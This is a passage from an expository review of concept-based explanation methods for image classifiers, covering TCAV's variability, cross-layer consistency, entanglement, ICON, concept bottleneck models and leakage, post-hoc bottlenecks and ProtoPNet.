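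De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a language model, to judge from each explanation whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98 per cent of the time with their method, 72 per cent with Grad-CAM and 66 per cent with Integrated Gradients. The comparison gave their method an advantage, because only its explanations included a number for each concept. It also doesn't show how well people would have done.

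### Predicting a model's answers from concepts

Schrouff and colleagues tested their explanations by asking 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict, for 40 pictures, whether a network's top answer would be "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network, including examples of its predictions. Some participants also saw global concept scores for the class, and others saw both these and the ICS scores for each picture.

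| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global concept scores | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local concept scores | 23 | 82% |

Global scores alone didn't help and may have done slight harm, while adding local scores clearly helped. The task was about single pictures, many of them borderline cases such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so it wasn't well suited to global explanations. The local scores helped least on the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, where a user would need them most. They raised accuracy on those pictures only from 68 to 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. No group saw saliency maps, so the study doesn't show that explanations based on concepts work better than those based on pixels.

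Some participants wondered whether the chosen concepts covered everything the network used. Yeh and colleagues describe a way to check. Take only the concept scores of each image, meaning how far its activations extend along each CAV, and train a new model to recover the network's prediction from them. The concepts' completeness is then

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy using the concept scores} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

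A completeness score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. This differs from completeness in Integrated Gradients, which requires the importances to add up to the change in output.

A nearly full list of concepts can be useless. Suppose a network receives ten independent random bits and outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. With all ten bits as concepts, η is 1. If the user leaves out any one, the other nine give no information about the output and η falls to 0, even though the network uses all nine.

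## How reliable concept scores are

To compute a TCAV score, the user chooses the concept pictures, the random pictures for comparison and the layer, and each of these choices can change the score even when the network stays the same. A stable score can still be wrong about what the network uses.

### A vector that settles and a score that may not

Running TCAV twice on one network, with the same pictures of stripes but different random pictures, produces two different CAVs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* notes that the score might be 0.7 in the first run and 0.5 in the second, so that stripes seem to matter in one run and not in the other. The paper keeps the concept pictures fixed and varies the number of random pictures, N. It proves that, under mild conditions, the CAV's variance, summed over all its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N.

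To check this, the researchers raised N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each size and repeated the procedure ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N for image classifiers and for networks that process tables, text, or pictures with text. For any single picture, the variance of the derivative along the CAV fell at the same rate, because the derivative is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling.

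The cause is that TCAV counts signs. *α-TCAV* models the derivative for one picture as a number S that varies around its true value μ with variance σ²/N. The picture then counts as positive with probability

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each picture casts a vote of 0 or 1, and a vote that is positive with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

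| Pictures used for the CAV | Chance of a positive vote, μ/σ = 0.1 | Variance | Chance of a positive vote, μ = 0 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

More pictures make the vote more reliable when the concept has some effect. If the concept is neutral, the derivative gets closer to zero but is still either positive or negative, so the vote remains equally likely to go either way. The vote is almost as unreliable for very weak effects. With μ/σ = 0.01, reaching a probability of 0.98 would take 40,000 pictures.

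Counting over hundreds of zebra pictures doesn't average out the random variation in the CAV, because the same CAV is used for all of them. If it happens to tilt the wrong way, many of the derivatives near zero change sign together. Where the network is linear above the chosen layer, all the derivatives change sign at once and the score jumps between 0 and 1.

The two papers disagree about the remedy. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends splitting the random pictures into several sets and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. *α-TCAV* objects that each CAV is then trained on fewer pictures, which pushes the average score towards 0.5. By its formulas, for a concept with μ/σ = 0.1, a single CAV trained on 400 pictures gives a positive vote with probability 0.98 and a variance of 0.022. Five CAVs with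 80 pictures each give an average of 0.81 and a variance of 0.030, so the score is both closer to 0.5 and more variable. But for a neutral concept, the same split cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05.

*α-TCAV* proposes a softer vote, Φ(αS), which stays near ½ when the derivative is near zero. With α = √N/σ, the vote equals the probability that the concept really raises the logit, assuming no prior leaning either way. For a neutral concept, this vote also fails to converge as N grows. It is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance stays at 1/12, about 0.083. A smaller α, chosen to match the average of five CAVs, lowers the variance to 0.032.

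In tests on ten attributes and ten species of birds, the soft votes ranked the concepts almost exactly as the hard votes did. How the researchers built the reference CAV made a much larger difference. The share of positive derivatives could differ considerably between a CAV that pooled all the pictures and one that gave each species equal weight. A CAV for a wing colour may partly represent the species that have that colour, and smoothing can't correct that.

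### From one layer to the next

*Explaining Explainability* asks when two CAVs for the same concept, taken from different layers, can mean the same thing to the network. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if adding v₁ in the lower layer has the same effect as adding v₂ in the upper one, whatever the activations a:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

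Suppose this holds. Choose a matrix M for which Mv₁ = v₂, and let g(a) = f(a) − Ma. Then

$$g(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = g(a)$$

So g repeats every time the activations move by v₁, and f must be the sum of a linear function and a periodic one. Layers with ReLUs don't normally have this form. For example, adding 1 to an input of 2 raises a ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ matches both changes.

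Users don't need exactly consistent scores if the scores from different layers at least agree. To measure agreement, the researchers took the share p of layers in which a concept's TCAV score was above that of random CAVs, and calculated |2p − 1|. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and networks trained on Elements, a collection of artificial pictures they had made for such experiments. Each Elements picture contains several shapes with chosen colours and textures, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangle". An accurate network has to use those properties, so the researchers know roughly what a correct explanation looks like.

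Agreement between layers averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet. But it was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of concept-class pairs on Elements and 14 per cent on ImageNet, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. For tigers and leopards, stripes seemed important in the penultimate layer and unimportant in earlier ones, although linear classifiers recognised stripes with over 96 per cent accuracy in every layer.

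The paper recommends making CAVs for several layers. This shows when layers disagree, but not which one is right. In a melanoma classifier, a ruler in the photograph appeared to raise the logit in one layer and lower it in another. The accuracies of the two layers' CAVs differed by less than one per cent, so there was no reason to trust one layer over the other.

### Found in the activations, used for the answer

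Researchers call a concept decodable if a linear classifier can recognise it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for triangles and the second for red, and the logit of the class "triangle" equals the first activation. A linear classifier can detect red perfectly from this layer, but the network doesn't use it.

TCAV's directional derivative is meant to distinguish these cases. In the example, the gradient of the logit is (1, 0) and a clean CAV for red is (0, 1). Their dot product, which measures the logit's sensitivity to red, is 0.

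But the CAV isolates red only if the red and random pictures don't differ in other ways. Suppose 80 per cent of the red pictures contain a triangle, but only 30 per cent of the random ones do. The activations might then average (0.8, 1) for red pictures and (0.3, 0.2) for random ones. The difference is (0.5, 0.8), which, scaled to length 1, gives a derivative of 0.53 for every picture. Red therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as triangles. It would still get 1 if the shares were 31 and 30 per cent, because the score depends only on the derivative's sign. A trained classifier may give triangles less weight than the difference between averages does, but any positive weight would produce the same score.

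*Explaining Explainability* calls this entanglement and produces it with three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity in the first version and a slight one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

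For the class "striped triangles", the first version gave consistently high scores only to stripes and triangles, but the second also gave red a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used red. This accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but red might still have raised the logit of triangles it would have recognised anyway. Recolouring the triangles and recording the logit would show whether it did.

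Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV in *ICON decomposition* on a concept absent from the network's training data. They trained a classifier on skin photographs with no microscope lens in view. They then added an artificial lens to more and more of the melanomas in the test photographs, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. TCAV gave the lens substantial importance throughout, and its scores rose and fell even though the network stayed the same. Using the difference between averages as the CAV didn't help.

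A second test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens. The researchers added a timestamp, which was in none of the training pictures, to photographs that had the lens. The timestamp's share of the total TCAV importance varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent across test sets.

A network can respond to something that wasn't in its training data, so a non-zero score for the lens or the timestamp isn't necessarily an error. But this doesn't explain as well why the scores changed so much between similar test sets. At least in these experiments, the directional derivative didn't reliably separate what the network used from what occurred alongside it.

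Rane and colleagues propose an alternative, ICON, which analyzes all the concepts and the class label together. It finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts both, and repeats the process on what is left. If several concepts could account for the same variation, ICON attributes the variation to the one with the largest weight in the combination. Each concept's importance is the share of the layer's variance that it explains, and ICON also reports the share that no concept explains.

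In the final layers, ICON gave the unfamiliar lens and the timestamp less than 1 per cent of the importance. It also detected the lens when the network had learned it. As the proportion of melanomas with the lens in the training data rose from 0 to 90 per cent, the lens's share of the importance at the logits rose from about 0 to 43 per cent.

Rane and colleagues also compared ICON with linear probes, which score a concept by how well a linear model predicts it from the activations. They used 90 networks trained on simulated pictures and 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the picture. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance, and ICON at most 1.2 times.

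A network that estimates age from brain scans shows how a decodable concept can mislead. Linear probes ranked employment status highest after age. Older people are more likely to have retired, so activations that track age also carry information about employment. But ICON gave employment an importance of 0.000, and a statistical test that accounted for age and seven other concepts found no significant link between employment and the network's prediction.

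ICON does not use gradients, so it too measures association rather than the effect of changing a concept. Its rule for assigning shared variation is a convention that favours the strongest concept. If a network used both sex and body mass index, which are correlated, ICON might attribute part of the effect of body mass index to sex. It gives few false positives but may miss real but weaker influences.

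Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests. In a network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans, ICON's scores suggested that the network relied on sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This drop is stronger evidence that the network had used sex as a shortcut than any of the scores.

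### What the example pictures contain

Red triangles are one of many examples of concept pictures that contain more than the labelled concept. The pictures can also all show the concept in the same place. A CAV in a convolutional layer has separate weights for each place in the grid, so if the stripes are always on the left of the example pictures, the CAV represents stripes on the left. *Explaining Explainability* shows this with a map of the CAV's length at each place.

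The researchers also used this effect to show that the network responded differently to stripes depending on where they were. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs.

A CAV also depends on the comparison pictures. With random comparison pictures, linear classifiers for the melanoma network recognised medical features such as irregular blood vessels with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the researchers instead used pictures in which doctors had marked the feature as absent. The TCAV scores looked convincing because many agreed across layers and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

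But the CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, although the two should point in different directions. This is probably because both were trained against the same comparison pictures without vessels, so both partly represented vessels of any kind. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. Checking only for agreement between layers, or with medical opinion, would have missed this problem.

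In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues changed the whole probe dataset, the collection of labelled pictures that supplies the concepts. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first with the ADE20k dataset and then with Pascal. For 32 concepts present in both, the CAVs separated pictures well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it an average of 92 per cent of the time on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.267, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

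The two collections account for only part of this, since CAVs from separate halves of a single collection would differ too. Other methods showed the effect of the collections more clearly. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names single units in the network gave 60 of 123 units very different names with the two collections. It labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

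The same concept can also be much more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures, and only the Pascal explanation of "cornfield" includes dogs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but few collections have concept labels, so users often have little choice.

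Someone can also change a concept score by tampering with the pictures that define the concept. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, slightly altered concept pictures so that their activations moved away from the concept or towards another one, without changing the network or the pictures it was classifying. The concept "scaly" then seemed much less important to several classes of snake, and pictures of corgis seemed to show a concept that mattered to "honeycomb". The strength of the effect varied with the class and the layer. The effect persisted across 70 different sets of random pictures, so the usual safeguard against chance, which is to repeat TCAV with new random pictures, doesn't detect it.

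The attacks on saliency maps had to alter every picture whose map the attacker wanted to change. In an attack on concept scores, altering a few dozen of the pictures that define a concept affects every explanation that uses it. Brown and Kvinge call these pictures a single point of failure. Users who collect their own concept pictures are less exposed to this attack than those who download a shared set.

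### Concepts that are hard to recognise

An explanation such as "it is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that toilets should then be easier to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear models to detect each concept from another network's activations and scored them by normalised average precision, where 100 is perfect. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, but the five main concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6 (screen door) and 39.9 (toilet). The median score was 7.6 for all concepts in the collection and 37.5 for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3 for concepts and 65.9 for species.

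They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That is too strict as a rule, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent clues are each right 65 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 76 per cent of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from fixtures that it detects less reliably than the room itself. Still, the finding is a reason not to read an explanation as a list of things the network has identified with confidence.

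People have trouble recognising the concepts too. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers and gave each of them ten photographs. One group chose a class for each photograph by looking at example pictures of each class. The others marked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a program added up the weights of the marked concepts to score four possible classes. The table shows how often the chosen class, or the highest-scoring one, matched the network's answer.

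| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts, but the class was correct about as often. The concepts gave little advantage over example pictures, which were quicker to use. The study used only photographs for which correct labels would lead the explanation to the network's answer, so the errors came from people misjudging what was in the picture.

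Most participants (82 per cent) preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore set an upper limit of 32, while some existing methods use more than 1,000. The limit rests mainly on that preference, because no participant had to work with 64 concepts and accuracy had not fallen when the number reached 32. The participants had little background in machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

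### What better practice can repair

Many of these failures come from the example pictures, and the user can fix or at least detect them. Using more pictures makes the CAV itself more stable. In the melanoma study, randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAVs for dark borders and other possible artefacts more accurate. Comparing the CAVs of opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vessels, reveals a bad set of comparison pictures. If red pictures mostly contain triangles, the user can add red squares and blue triangles. A neutral concept's score is unstable because it counts only the signs of the derivatives, so reporting their sizes as well removes this instability.

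TCAV would still fail in other ways even with perfect example pictures, because it represents a concept as one direction in one layer. If the network encodes red and triangles along the same direction, no set of pictures will produce a CAV for red alone. And because of the ReLUs between two layers, one direction in the lower layer generally can't have the same effect as one direction in the upper layer for every picture.

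A concept may not correspond to a direction. Suppose it is present when exactly one of two activations is high. The pictures with the concept lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those without it at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between the averages is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. For this reason, some methods represent a concept as a region with a curved boundary. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the computing time of these methods grows with the square of the number of random pictures, while ordinary CAVs take time proportional to that number.

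It is hard to say how often networks store concepts in this way. In the network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained. ICON can't show whether the unexplained part comes from concepts that nobody supplied or from supplied concepts that no straight line can capture.

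## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

TCAV looks for a concept in a trained network, which may not store that concept as a direction or use it at all. A designer can avoid this search by training the network to predict named concepts as an intermediate step, in line with Rudin's advice to build models that people can follow. The idea was already old in 2020 and had become less popular because ordinary networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a classifier that first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the class from that list alone.

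### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns an image x into k concept scores, and the second, f, turns those scores into the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

A designer converts an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units and training each unit to match one concept. Every training picture therefore needs concept labels as well as a class label, but the trained network doesn't need any labels for new pictures.

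Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, so the two functions meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where the L's are the errors on the class and on each concept, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. With λ at 0, the model is an ordinary network.

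Tests of these models used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The X-ray models graded arthritis on a four-step scale using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bird models chose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as a red wing.

| Training | X-ray error (root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
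|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists base the grade on the same ten concepts. With a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did about as well as the ordinary network with all of it. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

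The models got about 3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong. Linear classifiers that detected the same concepts from the ordinary network's activations, as TCAV does, got 9 per cent wrong. So when a designer knows in advance which concepts matter, training the network on them works better than searching for them later.

Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds in training and was only weakly associated with any one background. Koh and colleagues caution that another set of concepts might not protect against such a change in backgrounds.

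### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the scan, she can change that concept's value, and f will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. She can also intervene to test whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the spur. This is harder with a CAV, because a direction that detects a concept doesn't show how to change that concept alone.

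To simulate such corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true labels from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, although it took correcting several groups of concepts to make a large difference.

The simulated expert never made a mistake. In the bird experiment, it also had the advantage of supplying values that described the species, even when the bird in the photograph looked different. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers had given all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, and they didn't test the models with real radiologists or birdwatchers.

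Before any corrections, the independent model had a slightly higher X-ray error than the others, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. One joint model, trained with λ at 0.01, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Its f had learned to work with g's scores, which no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### Leakage

Concept predictions can carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean, which researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so knowing that an animal has fur and a tail doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog. But suppose g gives a cat 0.59 for fur and 0.51 for tail, and gives a dog 0.51 for fur and 0.59 for tail. A person would read all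 four scores as "present", but f can identify the animal from which score is larger.

Joint training encourages leakage because shifting the concept scores slightly reduces class error a lot while adding hardly any concept error. Leakage also spoils interventions. If a user correctly sets "fur" to 1 for a dog, the fur score becomes larger than the tail score, and the model changes its answer to "cat".

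Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. If the bottleneck works, such a model shouldn't do much better than a predictor given the true value of that concept. Across the ten concepts, the predictors given the true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, but the joint models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the predictors given the true value.

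Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps of the concept scores in the bird models. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This could mean that g recognises the species and infers the concepts from it. But the researchers used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and they acknowledge that such methods may be poorly suited to the task.

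Leakage can occur even if g never sees a class label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The model was still right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

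The probabilities of "4" and "5" are never exactly zero, and they depend on how far an image lies from g's boundary for each concept, so they carry information about the image's position relative to the others. In this data, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Similarly, a predicted "increase in tremors" might help a model diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease were unrelated in the data.

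In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is present, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the missing third. A model given only the true values of those two can rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at most 87.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model scored 99.9 per cent, so its two concept scores must also have encoded the third property. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing property didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn that property.

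### Blocking the leak or allowing it

The most direct remedy is to pass f only a yes or no for each concept. Researchers call these hard concepts, and call concepts given as probabilities soft. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested both kinds on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft concepts but fell to about 50 per cent with hard ones, as expected for uninformative concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts don't fully solve the problem, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can encode a lot of information about an image.

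Hard concepts also make the model less accurate. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to predicting each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each with a probability of 0.5. A model that draws the two concepts independently will give the animal both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. They instead predict the concepts one after another, each based partly on those before it, so a model that has drawn "fur" can rule out "scales".

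The rest of the loss comes from missing concepts. For these, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. They measure how much the named concepts c cover by

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

where I is mutual information, y the class and x the image. In the example with three properties, the answer contains one bit of information. The two named concepts settle it half the time and leave it even otherwise, so they supply half a bit, and C is 0.5 if the image settles the answer completely.

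Havasi and colleagues report that the side channel made hard models more accurate without harming their concept predictions or interventions. A user who needs a full explanation can switch the channel off and predict from the named concepts alone. However, Koh and colleagues had pointed out a drawback of channels that bypass the concepts. Such a channel may carry its own evidence about bone spurs, for example, which remains after a user corrects the named concept "bone spur".

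*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent, and its concept predictions were about as good.

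Models with so many extra units normally learn to ignore corrections. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones during training and also trains the model to minimise the resulting class error. Corrections then improved the larger model's accuracy too. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the independent model's five largest, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts.

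The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Five weights of 1 add up to 5, but 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, so the unnamed units together could still decide the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if concepts are missing, the remaining ones can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. But if f receives only the concepts, they account for everything f does, and the missing ones only make the model less accurate. A birdwatcher might still reasonably prefer 73 per cent accuracy with a partial explanation to 48 per cent with a full one.

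### Concepts without hand labelling

Few datasets have concept labels for every picture. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model doesn't need them because it starts from a trained network, which it leaves unchanged. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested a version in which the designer makes a CAV for each concept from about 100 example pictures. Multiplying an image's activations by these CAVs gives its concept scores, and a new linear classifier predicts the class from the scores.

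An image-text model can replace even those example pictures. CLIP, the best known, was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar lists of numbers, so its list for the word "striped" can serve as a concept vector. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods, which label the training pictures with concepts. Label-free models use the similarity CLIP computes between a picture and a concept's text as the label, and a language model can supply the list of concepts. VLG-CBM instead uses Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a written description, to mark which concepts each picture contains.

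These models can now be nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) extracts concepts from CLIP's activations and names them with a language model that can read images. By the paper's own figures, its model averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.38 per cent for an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP network. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restricts each prediction to about five concepts, which makes the explanation short enough to read. Its model averaged 71.08 per cent on four datasets, 2.48 points more than VLG-CBM. In tests where the models had been adapted to the dataset, it was 3.94 points behind CLIP on average.

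High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts mean anything, however. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, published methods did only slightly better than the same number of random vectors. Two activations are enough to see why. Suppose the original network's logit is a₁ + 3a₂, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores

$$s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad s_2 = a_1 + a_2$$

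Then −2s₁ + 5s₂ equals a₁ + 3a₂, so a linear classifier can recover the original logit exactly. If someone had named the scores "striped" and "red", the model's answers would seem to be based on stripes and redness. With many activations, this works only if there are enough concepts to preserve the information in them, which is one reason to limit each prediction to a few concepts, as Shi and colleagues do.

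### Whether the concepts are in the picture

Aysel and colleagues checked the explanations of a post-hoc model against the labels in the bird dataset. For each test picture, they multiplied every concept's score by its weight for the predicted species and ranked the concepts by the result. The top concept was present in only 49.3 per cent of the pictures, and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

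Some of these concepts may have contributed because they were absent. If a species has a negative weight for "white throat" and the picture has a negative score for it, the product is positive, and "no white throat" would be a sensible reason to choose a redstart. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present 84.3 per cent of the time, so the model detected concepts better than the first figures suggest. But a list of concept names alone would still mislead a reader.

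Aysel and colleagues also tested whether the model located the concepts correctly. For each concept, they made a heatmap from its CAV and the network's last feature maps, then checked whether the brightest twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the relevant body part. It did for 13.3 per cent of the top concepts, compared with about 8 per cent expected from a randomly placed region of the same size. The brightest half of the picture contained the centre for 59 per cent. They expect that a concept bottleneck model trained on labels for each picture would do better, but they didn't test one.

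Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, and the model had to choose among 36 combinations of colour, texture and shape. They call a model's concepts faithful if its concept scores agree with the true concepts in the pictures it classifies. This definition is narrower than faithfulness to everything the network uses.

For the final step, they compared the usual trained classifier, which can compensate for bad concept scores, with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, which can't.

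| Source of the concept labels | Correct concepts | Correct classes, trained classifier | Correct classes, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures like those in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
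| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All six models look excellent when judged by the trained classifier. With the correct rule, however, the model based on Grounding DINO barely beats the accuracy of guessing, about 3 per cent. It still got 85 per cent of the concepts right, probably because most concepts are absent from a picture with one object, so a detector that keeps outputting "absent" is usually correct. The test is difficult for Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs and here had to recognise geometric shapes on a white background.

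Random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm, whereas the mistakes of the image-text models did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for common ways of training, wrong labels leave the concept scores intact if

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c)\,a_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every activation } a_j$$

where c is the true label and c̃ the one used in training. Random errors cancel out in this average. But if a program reports a boat whenever it sees water, its errors go together with the activations for water, and the concept "boat" comes to mean partly water.

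Concepts can also fail when the labels are right but the example pictures look different from those in the task, as the second row shows. A simple check, which needs no concept labels for the task, is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of pictures using their activations. In the Elements tests, the more easily the classifier could do this, the more errors the concept scores contained, with a correlation above 0.9.

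### Explaining by likeness to training pictures

Prototype networks explain a prediction by showing similar patches from the training pictures, without using named concepts. The best known is ProtoPNet, a 2019 design that Rudin helped to develop. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid, with a list of activations at each position. For each class, the network stores several prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. During training, each prototype is replaced with the most similar list from a training picture of that class, so that the network can display the corresponding patch.

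To classify a new photograph, the network finds the grid position closest to each prototype and converts the distance d into a similarity:

$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a very small number. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 2 scores 0.22. The logit of each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. A user might see that the network chose "redstart" because the bird's throat resembles the throat of a redstart in the training set.

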